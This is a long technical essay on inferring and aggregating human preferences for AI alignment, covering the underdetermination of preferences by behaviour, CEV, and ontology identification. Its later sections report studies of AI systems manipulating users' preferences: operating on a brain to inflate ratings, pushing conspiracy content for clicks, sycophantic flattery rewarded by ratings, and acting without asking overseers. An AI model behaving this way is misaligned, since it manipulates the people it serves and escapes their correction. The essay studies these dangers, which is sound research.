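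*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) examined how far people are from having a utility function. It tested all the axioms together on 154 people, who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at varying prices. Only 20 people made choices that perfectly fit some increasing utility function, and nobody's choices perfectly fit expected utility. The paper also measured how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the inconsistencies, and for 29% of people, less than 10% was enough to fit expected utility. An approximate u_i may therefore describe some people fairly well, at least when dividing small sums of money.

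### Answers that depend on the question

The way someone asks can also change the answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports an experiment in which 48% of 104 people picked one option over another when choosing directly between them. Another 170 people did a matching task, filling in a missing figure to make the two options equally good, and only 12% of their answers favoured the same option. Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found a similar reversal within individuals. People often chose a bet with a good chance of winning over one with a larger prize, then bid more money for the second bet.

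An AI that learned from choices would conclude that these people preferred the first bet, while an AI that learned from prices would conclude the opposite. More data of the same kind would only make each AI more confident.

### What remains of a partial ordering

Perhaps people have no preference between some options until a question forces them to form one. This would violate completeness, the axiom that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), decision theorists have doubted this axiom from the beginning, and the statistician Leonard Savage was already discussing how hard it is to tell indifference from having no preference.

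A small bonus can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. If Ana is indifferent between tea and coffee, she will choose the tea when a penny is added to it. But if she cannot compare a career in music with one in law, adding a penny to the law salary won't decide it for her. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) gives people a financial reason to mark every option they like best on each of many menus. Someone who is indifferent between two options should rank both the same way against any third option, but someone who cannot compare them need not.

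Theorists usually represent incomplete preferences by the method described earlier for vague ones, a set of utility functions that must all agree before one option ranks above another. Suppose Ana's set contains two functions that agree about P, R and S, but one gives Q a value of 6 and the other gives it 9. With equal weights, Q's total for the three people is 16 or 19, while R's is 18. The AI can still rule out P and S, but it cannot choose between Q and R without deciding something Ana has not decided.

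Sets of utility functions can give odd results for gambles. Suppose one of Ana's two functions assigns 10 to music and 0 to law, the other assigns 0 to music and 10 to law, and both assign 4 to teaching. She cannot compare music or law with teaching. But a coin toss between music and law is worth 5 on both functions, so she must prefer the toss to teaching, even though she prefers neither outcome to teaching. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) argues that rational preferences should not work this way, and proves that when preferences are incomplete over enough options, avoiding this result requires giving up the independence axiom. Replacing u_i with a set of functions therefore weakens the formula and still imposes a debatable theory of how people should treat risk.

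### Working backwards from behaviour

Suppose Ana does have a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a high reward. Inferring a reward function this way requires a model of how people turn goals into actions.

The simplest model assumes that people always choose the best action. A more forgiving one, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common choice in machine learning. The probability of choosing c is proportional to

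exp(β × expected utility of c),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect reliability. Ana values P at 4 more than Q, so she picks P 73% of the time if β is 0.25 and 98% of the time if β is 1.

The observer can infer only the product of β and the utility difference. Someone who picks P 98% of the time may care a great deal about the difference, or may care little and choose carefully. If an AI assumed the same β for everyone and added up their utilities, it would give more weight to people who choose more consistently. This way of measuring utility therefore includes an interpersonal comparison that nobody has justified.

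The model also fails badly when people's errors follow a pattern. When fitted to the first participant's choices between neighbouring gambles, it predicts that he will choose a over e more than 99% of the time, but he did so 15% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other departures that random noise cannot explain, including that people respond to how a choice is framed, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and misjudge probabilities.

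### The same behaviour with opposite goals

A natural remedy is to have the AI learn people's errors along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps reward functions to policies. A policy is a rule giving the person's action in every situation. The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

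For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The AI in this theorem already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help it.

Suppose Ana can have P or Q and chooses P. Here are three ways to read her choice.

| Reading | Reward for P | Reward for Q | How she plans | What would serve her |
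|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | P |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes P regardless of reward | Either |
| Anti-rational with reversed goals | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Q |

In the third reading, Ana is anti-rational. She plans as skilfully as in the first, but always towards what she likes least. All three readings predict her choice perfectly. If she later chooses Q over R, each can account for that choice in the same way.

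Nobody believes the third reading, and scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits also generates π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. Given π, each reading in the table needs only a few more lines of code. For example, "Takes P regardless" is π with a reward of zero attached. All three readings are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

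Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible account of Ana from its opposite. Negating both parts of a realistic pair (p, R), with all her biases in p, leaves the behaviour the same because the two minus signs cancel, and it makes the program barely longer.

They also conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex than the readings in the table, because a realistic planner has to contain the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. The simplicity results also depend on the programming language. Someone could contrive a language in which the realistic pair is the shortest string, but no one has a reason to choose that language without already knowing which pair is realistic.

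People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them, so the theorem does not show that people's goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they make, and that an AI needs such assumptions too.

### Evidence beyond choices

Psychology is one source of assumptions. An AI that accounts for people's tendency to overvalue immediate rewards can interpret a smoker's next cigarette as a lapse rather than proof that the smoker wants to smoke for life. Researchers have built programs that infer this kind of bias and a person's preferences together. But the list of known biases is incomplete, and a program will attribute the effects of any missing bias to a preference the person doesn't have. Other researchers start by modeling the person as a nearly rational planner, then adjust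 the model to fit the data. This assumption sensibly rules out the reversed reading, in which people want the opposite of what they choose, but the result depends on how close to rational the starting model is.

Asking Ana what she wants does not avoid the problem, because speech is also behaviour in the theorem. A planner that always aims at the worst result would make her say "I want P" when she wanted Q. Her words are evidence of what she wants only if the AI assumes that she usually tells the truth and knows what she wants. Both assumptions are reasonable for most everyday wishes, but they are weaker when her answer changes with the wording of the question or when she could gain by exaggerating.

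Evidence from the brain can help distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker in which Alice has a strong hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She might want to win money and be judging by her cards, or she might want to lose to Bob to flatter him and be judging by his confidence. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. The mental processes differ, however. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half.

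Examining Alice's brain would not settle the matter by itself, because its parts carry no labels such as "chance of winning". Someone has to work out what each pattern of activity stands for. Caspar Oesterheld's Bayesian method for extracting goals from a physical description of an agent also needs prior assumptions of this kind.

### Armstrong's programme for building one function

Armstrong's own response was to openly assume that people's preferences are located in the models they use to think about the world, and to build on that assumption. He described the programme in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). For example, when Ana imagines going to a film with a friend and finds that better than going alone, she has a partial preference. It is partial because it compares two situations that differ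 in one respect and ignores nearly everything else.

Most of Ana's partial preferences are not in her mind at any given moment, so the AI would have to work out how she would respond to short hypothetical questions. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives an example of a question that is already too complicated, which is whether ten firefighters should save a relic from a burning cathedral if there is a 10% chance that all of them will die. Ana would answer it through a chain of reasoning that draws on several preferences, so her answer would not reveal a single one.

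The AI then combines Ana's preferences into a single utility function. By default, it adds up her preferences about the world, weighting each by its strength. Preferences about what sort of person to be are more fragile, so it combines them in a way that avoids losing too much of any one. Her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less envious, can change the weights or override these defaults.

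Adding can go wrong even in small cases. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives an example in which two options tie although the only direct comparison favours one of them. The same would happen if the AI had learned that Ana prefers P to Q, Q to R and Q to S, and scored each comparison as half a point for the winner and minus half a point for the loser. P would get 0.5, and Q would get −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5, which is also 0.5. If the AI also asked her to compare P with R and S, and she preferred P both times, P would rise to 1.5 and the tie would break. The result therefore depends on which questions the AI asked. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and it too suggests there may be a cleaner way of combining them.

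Armstrong worries more that human values are underdefined than that they are contradictory, because most conflicting wishes allow a compromise. If an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, people may see a tyranny they should resist or a democratic result they should tolerate. Many have no preference about the case because they have never considered one like it. A superhuman AI could produce many such cases, and Armstrong advises against going far into futures where our moral categories break down.

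He wants the result to be a utility function because he expects other kinds of preferences to drift or to lose value through inconsistency. The programme depends on four assumptions: that what people model as better is what they want, that an AI can find those models in a brain, that hypothetical questions reveal preferences instead of creating them, and that the strengths of one person's wishes can be compared. No experiment could confirm the first assumption, because it is a decision about what to count as a preference.

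### Assistance games

Armstrong's programme aims to produce u_i and then hand it over, whereas the AI in an assistance game never needs a finished version. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same world and both aim to maximise the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with probabilities over possible reward functions and updates them as it watches the human act.

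A robot that is uncertain about a person's utility function has a reason to ask her before it acts. Suppose the robot has a plan that is worth either 10 or −10 to Ana, and it thinks the probability that the plan is worth 10 is 0.6. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and dropping the plan has a value of 0. If the robot lets Ana decide, and she approves the plan only when it is good for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

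That advantage shrinks if Ana makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, asking is worth 5, which is still better than acting. But if the robot has learned enough to put the chance that the plan is good at 0.95, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so the robot goes ahead without her. This is correct if its probabilities are right. If it started with a poor model of Ana, it may be 95% sure of something false, and it will go ahead without asking her when she most needs to correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

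The approach assumes that Ana has a stable reward function and knows it well enough to act on it, that the robot's initial list of possibilities includes that function, and that the robot has a roughly correct model of how her goals affect her behaviour. The theorem about planners applies to the last assumption. A robot that started with equal probabilities for a rational Ana and for her mirror image would learn nothing from her refusal, because "no" from one means the same as "yes" from the other. Assistance games make good use of assumptions about human planning, but those assumptions have to come from somewhere else.

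### Predicting what someone will choose

Language models can now predict many human choices without an explicit theory of planning. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. Whitfill and Slocum's models similarly predict what people would pay for better answers.

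Better prediction helps an AI anticipate what someone will approve of, but it does not produce u_i. An ideal predictor would predict the circular choices of Tversky's first participant. It would also predict the choices of the 154 people whom Dembo and colleagues studied, and for 134 of them, those choices fit no increasing utility function. To turn such predictions into a utility function, someone would have to decide which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour is not enough to decide this, even if the AI can predict it perfectly.

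A model of a person's choices may correctly predict that the person would choose one bet but pay more for the other. It will also produce an answer about a future that nobody has considered, even where the person has no preference to predict.

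## Wishes people would have if better informed, and wishes the AI has changed

An AI that predicted Ana's choices perfectly would also predict her mistakes, and she might not want its help in making them. Her wishes will also change over the years, partly because of what the AI does. Even if we knew every person's utility function at every moment, the schema would still need a rule for whether u_i is the person's present utility function, a later one, or the one they would have with better information.

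### The box with the diamond

In the paper on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky introduces the word "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for A. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that followed Fred's present preference between the boxes would give him box A, which is empty.

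A helper could tell Fred the truth, open both boxes, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Fred may care which of these happens, so his utility function has to cover how he gets the diamond as well as whether he gets it.

Yudkowsky outlined how an AI might compute a volition in a comment on a later forum post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. The AI builds a model that predicts a person's decisions, including a decision to drink a glass of bleach. If the model separates the person's ultimate values from their beliefs, the AI can replace the beliefs with its own and run the model again. The model then predicts that the person would choose water. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an AI cannot make the separation this method requires from behaviour alone.

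### Spread, muddle and distance

The diamond requires one extra fact. Yudkowsky then imagines asking what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like, when Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers. Fred would need years of study, he might write different code depending on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognise the person who wrote it. Yudkowsky names three measures of what can go wrong:

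- Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. Fred might certainly want a banana tomorrow, or he might have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on events that nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's wish is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he did not get one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person. At a short distance, Fred agrees as soon as he hears the explanation. At a medium distance, he needs long education and argument before the conclusion seems obvious. At a long distance, he finds it incomprehensible.

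Circular preferences are a form of muddle. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once, serve the one this person would enjoy most, or work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If what they would ask for depends heavily on how the problem is explained to them, Arbital recommends using one of the simpler methods instead.

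Yudkowsky thinks that people should extrapolate their friends' wishes only a short distance, because they extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that. Yudkowsky allows an AI to extrapolate further. But Fred can't check a long-distance extrapolation, because he can't understand the answer, so people would have to trust the procedure that produced it.

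### Extrapolation as an operator on people

We can write this procedure as an operator E, which takes the actual people 1 to n and returns imagined versions of them, 1* to n*:

(1*, ..., n*) = E(1, ..., n; K, T, S, G).

K is the information that E adds, T the extra time and ability to think, S the changes people would make to themselves, and G the company in which they would develop. If u_i* is the utility function of the imagined person i*, the condition for Friendliness becomes

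U_A = F(u_1*, ..., u_n*).

Each u_i* has to rank outcomes for the actual person. A fully informed Fred doesn't need lessons in choosing boxes, but he can see that the actual Fred does.

The information K is the easiest setting to describe, but the order in which people receive it can change the AI's choice. With the original numbers, the AI chooses R, which totals 18 against 16 for Q. Chen rates R at 8. Suppose Chen has yet to hear two arguments about R, one supporting a rating of 2 and the other a rating of 8, and each moves Chen's rating halfway to the figure it supports. If Chen hears the unfavourable argument first, the rating falls to 5 and then rises to 6.5. R's total is then 16.5, so the AI still chooses R. In the other order, the rating stays at 8 and then falls to 5, which gives R a total of 15, so the AI chooses Q. Averaging the two orders gives a rating of 5.75 and a total of 15.75,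 so the AI again chooses Q, by a narrow margin. But weighting the two orders equally is itself a choice, because nothing in Chen's mind does so.

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve, that his stated reason is a rationalisation, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI is supposed to ask whether Fred wants a desire included before it asks what his extrapolated self wants. But Fred might answer differently if he were better informed, and the AI can't find out what he would say then without first doing some extrapolating.

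E acts on the whole group at once because of the company G. Yudkowsky wants to know what people would wish if they "had grown up farther together", since people make one another kinder, and he does not want the AI to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell. He also expects the AI to leave out some social influences, such as trashy television. Whoever chooses those influences affects the result. Arbital concedes that even phrases like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. It suggests that designers might first have to build an AI that understands what people mean by their instructions, and then instruct it to extrapolate.

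### Objections to ideal advisers

Moral philosophers had already proposed a similar idea as a theory of what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick suggested theories of this kind, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed them. Rosati (1995) called them "Ideal Advisor" theories. On these theories, what is good for Ana is what a fully informed Ana would want for her actual self. Loeb (1995) traces their appeal to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected with what moves her, and that her motives are better when she is not mistaken about the facts.

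The philosopher David Sobel attacked these theories in 1994. An adviser has to compare the lives Ana might lead, and Sobel argued that some lives can be judged only by living them. If the adviser lives them one after another, the earlier lives bias its experience of the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its separate verdicts may conflict. He added that an adviser used to near-perfect experiences might conclude that the actual Ana would be better off dead.

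Yudkowsky replied in the same comments that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but that he did not consider this a reason to give him heroin. In his view, the adviser should therefore judge possible lives by his present values, which include care for his future selves, without adopting the feelings that go with each life. He admitted that he did not know how an adviser could value conscious experiences without having any. To resolve conflicting verdicts, he suggested Bostrom's parliament. Cederborg later showed that this scheme is open to extortion, although versions of one person are probably less inclined to torture one another than fanatics and heretics are.

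Yudkowsky replies that an adviser who recommended death would be treating ordinary life as a loss relative to its own high position. People weigh losses about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains, and this habit can produce circular preferences, so an AI would have to remove it from the model anyway. Another commenter thought the adviser would recommend raising Ana to its own level rather than killing her. That is kinder, but the actual Ana might find the change frightening or incomprehensible.

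The forum post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and says its weak point is the premise that the adviser must never err. It also reports replies from two theses. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and awarding points to break ties, which gives a rough ranking like the ones people make in ordinary life. Anton Tupa denies that an adviser must live a life to evaluate it. A rough ranking would satisfy most engineers, as long as there is something definite for it to approximate.

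Sobel has a deeper reason to doubt that. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana may treasure a few old friends partly because she has one life and cannot know everybody. An adviser who remembers a thousand lives might not care about those friends at all. One response is to correct people's preferences less. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends theories that use the informed ones, which in Yudkowsky's terms would usually mean extrapolating over a shorter distance.

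The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone should correct preferences. People check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right. Likewise, if Ana's wants determine what is good for her, it is unclear what improved wants would be more accurate about. Sobel defended the correction of preferences against this argument, and Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *On the limits of idealized values* observes that people already ask what they would think if they understood a situation better. Fred wants the diamond and not the box, so he has his own reason to want his beliefs corrected. It is harder to find such a reason for personality changes he has never asked for.

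### Christiano's exact definition

Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for strategies that refer an AI to human values instead of listing them. Such a strategy has to be defined exactly enough to compute or approximate. In Yudkowsky's comparison with chess, telling a program to make "good moves" is useless, but a program that can test whether a position is won has a target, even if it can only approximate the best play.

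In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define such a target mathematically in the essay *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The definition starts with detailed recordings of one person and uses them to pick out a mathematical function that gives that person's response to any input. It then places this simulated person in a simple virtual environment, with as much time as they need and a computer of unlimited power. The AI's utility function is whatever the person finally specifies.

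The AI reasons about the result of this process without anyone having to run it, as a mathematician can prove things about a number without calculating all its digits. Running the process would take far more computing power than exists. The AI could infer early on, for instance, that the person would be very unlikely to specify a function that favours human extinction.

Christiano's definition leaves most of E's settings to the simulated person, who decides what to learn, in what order, and whether to simulate other people for company. That person also chooses the aggregation rule F, and so decides how much everyone else counts. The outcome depends on the person staying sane and well-meaning through an immensely long period of reflection, and on the recordings picking out the person rather than some other function that also fits the recordings. Christiano did not consider the definition an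 adequate solution to controlling AI.

### An AI that gains by changing what people want

So far E has started from people as they are before the AI acts. If the formula uses the wishes people have afterwards, the AI can score well by making those wishes easy to satisfy. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, analysed this for an AI that learns a model of the world, including a model of each person, and then predicts possible futures. For each future z, the AI asks the modelled person d to rate recent experience between 0 and 1. The AI's utility is the average of

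u_d(at the end of z)(d's life in z)

over all people. The person's values at the end of z do the rating, and the AI's actions affect both those values and the life.

Suppose the AI can either improve Ana's life so that she rates it at 0.7, or operate on her brain so that she rates anything at 1. It operates. Hibbard's remedy is to replace the formula with

u_d(now)(d's life in z),

so that the Ana who exists before the AI acts rates both futures. If she gives the improved life 0.7 and life after the operation 0.1, the AI leaves her brain alone. He fixes the list of people at the same date, to remove a similar incentive to create people who are easy to please.

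The AI obtains the rating by connecting two copies of its model. Present Ana, in one copy, explores an interactive picture of the future world from the other copy and then rates it with a number. Hibbard admits that she is looking at the future rather than living it, that human values do not meet the conditions for a utility function, and that he has no proof that the AI avoids all unintended behaviour. He relies on nearly everyone rating human extinction close to 0. A subtler danger is that Ana explores only a short stretch of time, so she might approve of a pleasant scene without seeing what produced it.

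If Ana's values are fixed for ever, they can become outdated. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that an AI serving badly outdated values is the bigger risk. He therefore has the AI's program relearn people's values at regular intervals, whether or not its current utility function favours the change. This keeps the values up to date, but it creates the same problem as a moving population base, because an AI that foresees the next update has a reason to keep Ana from changing her mind.

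### Eight definitions for wishes that change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models both dangers in one framework. At each step the world is in a state s and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and designers have to decide which R_θ to use to score each step.

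In the paper's main example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100. Seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates seeing more at +100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original state. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state and there are three steps. The table applies the eight definitions that Carroll and colleagues compare.

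| Definition | Wishes that score each step | Score for three showings | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | 300 | Show |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | −300 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have had without the AI | −300 | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at that step, if the AI has not altered how they develop | Not allowed | Do nothing |
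| Myopic reward | Bob's at that step, ignoring the future | −100 at the first step | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen version of Bob | −300 or 300 | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version must rate the plan at least as high as doing nothing | Not allowed | Do nothing |

A system that learns to collect as many clicks as possible maximizes real-time reward. Over two steps, converting Bob yields the same total reward as leaving him alone, and over three or more it yields a higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

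The definitions that protect Bob here fail in other cases. If he is already a believer at the start, initial reward gives three more showings a score of 300. If he later lost his belief by chance, the AI would convert him back, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". An AI using initial reward can also push people away from the initial wishes it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but once he becomes one he hates the life and rates each step at −10. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one. Natural shifts has the same fault, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. A myopic AI never plans a slow conversion, but it will still serve clickbait, which pleases users now and destroys their trust later.

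The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe an AI that offers him piano lessons. He dreads the first lesson, loves the later ones, and loses his taste for them if they stop. Many people would want him to have the lessons, but the five definitions that kept him from conspiracy theories would also keep him from taking them. Carroll and colleagues observe that retelling an example in this way can make the same influence look desirable. The rewards and transitions are the same in both stories, so a formula that uses only those can't distinguish education from manipulation.

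Their own proposal, ParetoUD, requires that a plan be "unambiguously desirable", meaning that every version of the person rates it at least as high as inaction. Among such plans, the AI picks one that is Pareto-optimal across the versions. This would permit the lessons if the untaught Bob were indifferent to them. When the versions really disagree, often only inaction qualifies. For example, the AI could not help an addict whose addicted self objected.

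Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward, with the extrapolated person as the chosen version. An AI that serves u_i* gains nothing by making the actual Ana easy to please, unless u_i*, like Derek's ambition, favours a life that changes her for the worse. But E has to exclude the AI's own influence. Arbital warns against just predicting what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI's actions would affect the answer, and without the AI, people might have damaged their own minds by then. Yudkowsky noticed in 2004 that CEV predicts a future that its own output helps to shape, and he was still working out how to keep this from causing an infinite recursion.

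The framework assumes that the AI already knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. Better methods of learning preferences would therefore not remove the need to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

### Evidence from current systems

Conversations with AI can already change what people prefer. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people talked with a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points. The researchers had instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments don't show whether models tend to shift preferences without being told to.

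Incentives matter more in everyday use, because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, since the person judges an answer after it has had its effect, and suggest it may explain why chatbots flatter. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts made people surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. The participants also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the flattering model again, so a developer who trained on their ratings would reward the model for the change it had caused in them.

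## Finding people and their goals in the AI's model of the world

An AI could not use even a correct and complete utility function for Ana until someone connected it to the AI's own description of the world. The schema assumes that U_A and every u_i are defined over the same outcomes X. But Ana thinks about her future in terms of friends, meals and work, while an AI may represent it as particle positions, or as thousands of numbers that a neural network has learned to compute, with nothing labelled "Ana".

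### Whose concepts, and whose stomach

Jessica Taylor, who proposed scoring an AI by the world it ranks best, names ontology as one of two obstacles to making an AI pursue a human's goals. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. Some human concepts are mistaken, and an AI with a different kind of mind will have different concepts anyway, so it is hard to specify what in the AI's model corresponds to the thing a person wants.

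The other obstacle is that many goals are indexical: what they refer to depends on who has them. Ana and Ben each want good food in their own stomach. If v(x, j) is how good outcome x is from the position of agent j, Ana and Ben can share the same v and still disagree, because u_Ana(x) = v(x, Ana) and u_Ben(x) = v(x, Ben). If there is only one meal, each wants to eat it. An AI that copied v from Ana's brain but put itself in her place would maximise v(x, AI) and look after its own supplies instead of Ana's.

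Putting Ana back into the formula is easy on paper, where she has a name, but in a real model somebody has to specify which particles or learned features are Ana. Taylor thinks nobody has a general theory for doing this, especially for goals, such as aesthetic ones, that depend on the details of a particular mind. She compares the missing theory to relativity, which converts positions and velocities from one observer's frame to another's.

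Even very simple goals have the same problem. The forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* considers a function that equals 1 if you have coffee and 0 otherwise. Defining "having coffee" by the arrangement of atoms would be like defining a cat by the properties of pixels, which nobody building image-recognition software would try. The post concludes that if nobody can write such a function, proofs about utility functions have no bearing on real AI systems. One reply agreed that most of the difficulty of alignment lies in this problem, usually called ontology identification.

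### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

An AI that learns better physics may no longer be able to apply a goal it already had. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an AI that must keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI adopts a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything. The goal could instead be defined by the AI's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and an AI might manipulate inputs that only represent it.

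He proposes translating the goal instead. His method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a table T^x gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one. The translation then goes as follows:

1. Choose a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way.
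2. Start from a new state, translate it with φ, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the result back with ψ. Compare this with the new model's own prediction.
3. Make the same comparison starting from the old model, and check that translated states also lead to the right observations.
4. Adjust φ and ψ until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average old utility of the states that φ assigns to it.

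The total to minimise is

Σ_x D(T_1^x ‖ ψ T_0^x φ) + D(A_1 ‖ A_0 φ) + Σ_x D(T_0^x ‖ φ T_1^x ψ) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1 ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another and is 0 when they are equal.

De Blanc tested this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a simple search. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to an invented goal, standing in the second cell from the left.

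| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is preserved because the right-hand end stays the same. The invented goal becomes less precise. The AI now gets about half credit for standing in the middle cell, because that cell resembles two old cells equally, and the method doesn't take into account what the programmer would have wanted there.

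Matching is harder when the AI's observations can't distinguish what people care about from a substitute. Suppose that in one state of the old model Ana is in a sealed room, in another the room contains a convincing recording of her, and nothing the AI can do or sense would reveal the difference. De Blanc requires the match to depend only on the structure of the two models, so a map that swaps Ana with the recording scores as well as one that doesn't. An AI that valued her presence could therefore end up valuing the recording.

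De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also does not cover an AI whose sensors or motors change. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, such as when someone learns quantum mechanics but still cares about temperature.

### When the person has the poorer model

An AI that understands the world better than Ana does can misread her by assuming that she shares its understanding. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bicycle lane without knowing that it is one. An observer who doesn't account for this ignorance might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

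In the main example from Rane and colleagues, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by walking through a building. The building is unlocked, but she believes it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. Rane and colleagues simulated this with three mazes. A walker who did not notice the shortcuts reached the preferred goal in one maze and settled for the other goal in two. A program that inferred only the walker's rewards was wrong, with high confidence, about which goal the walker preferred. A program that inferred both the walker's rewards and the walker's beliefs about the maze got the preference right. The judgements of 100 human participants were closer to the second program's than to the first's.

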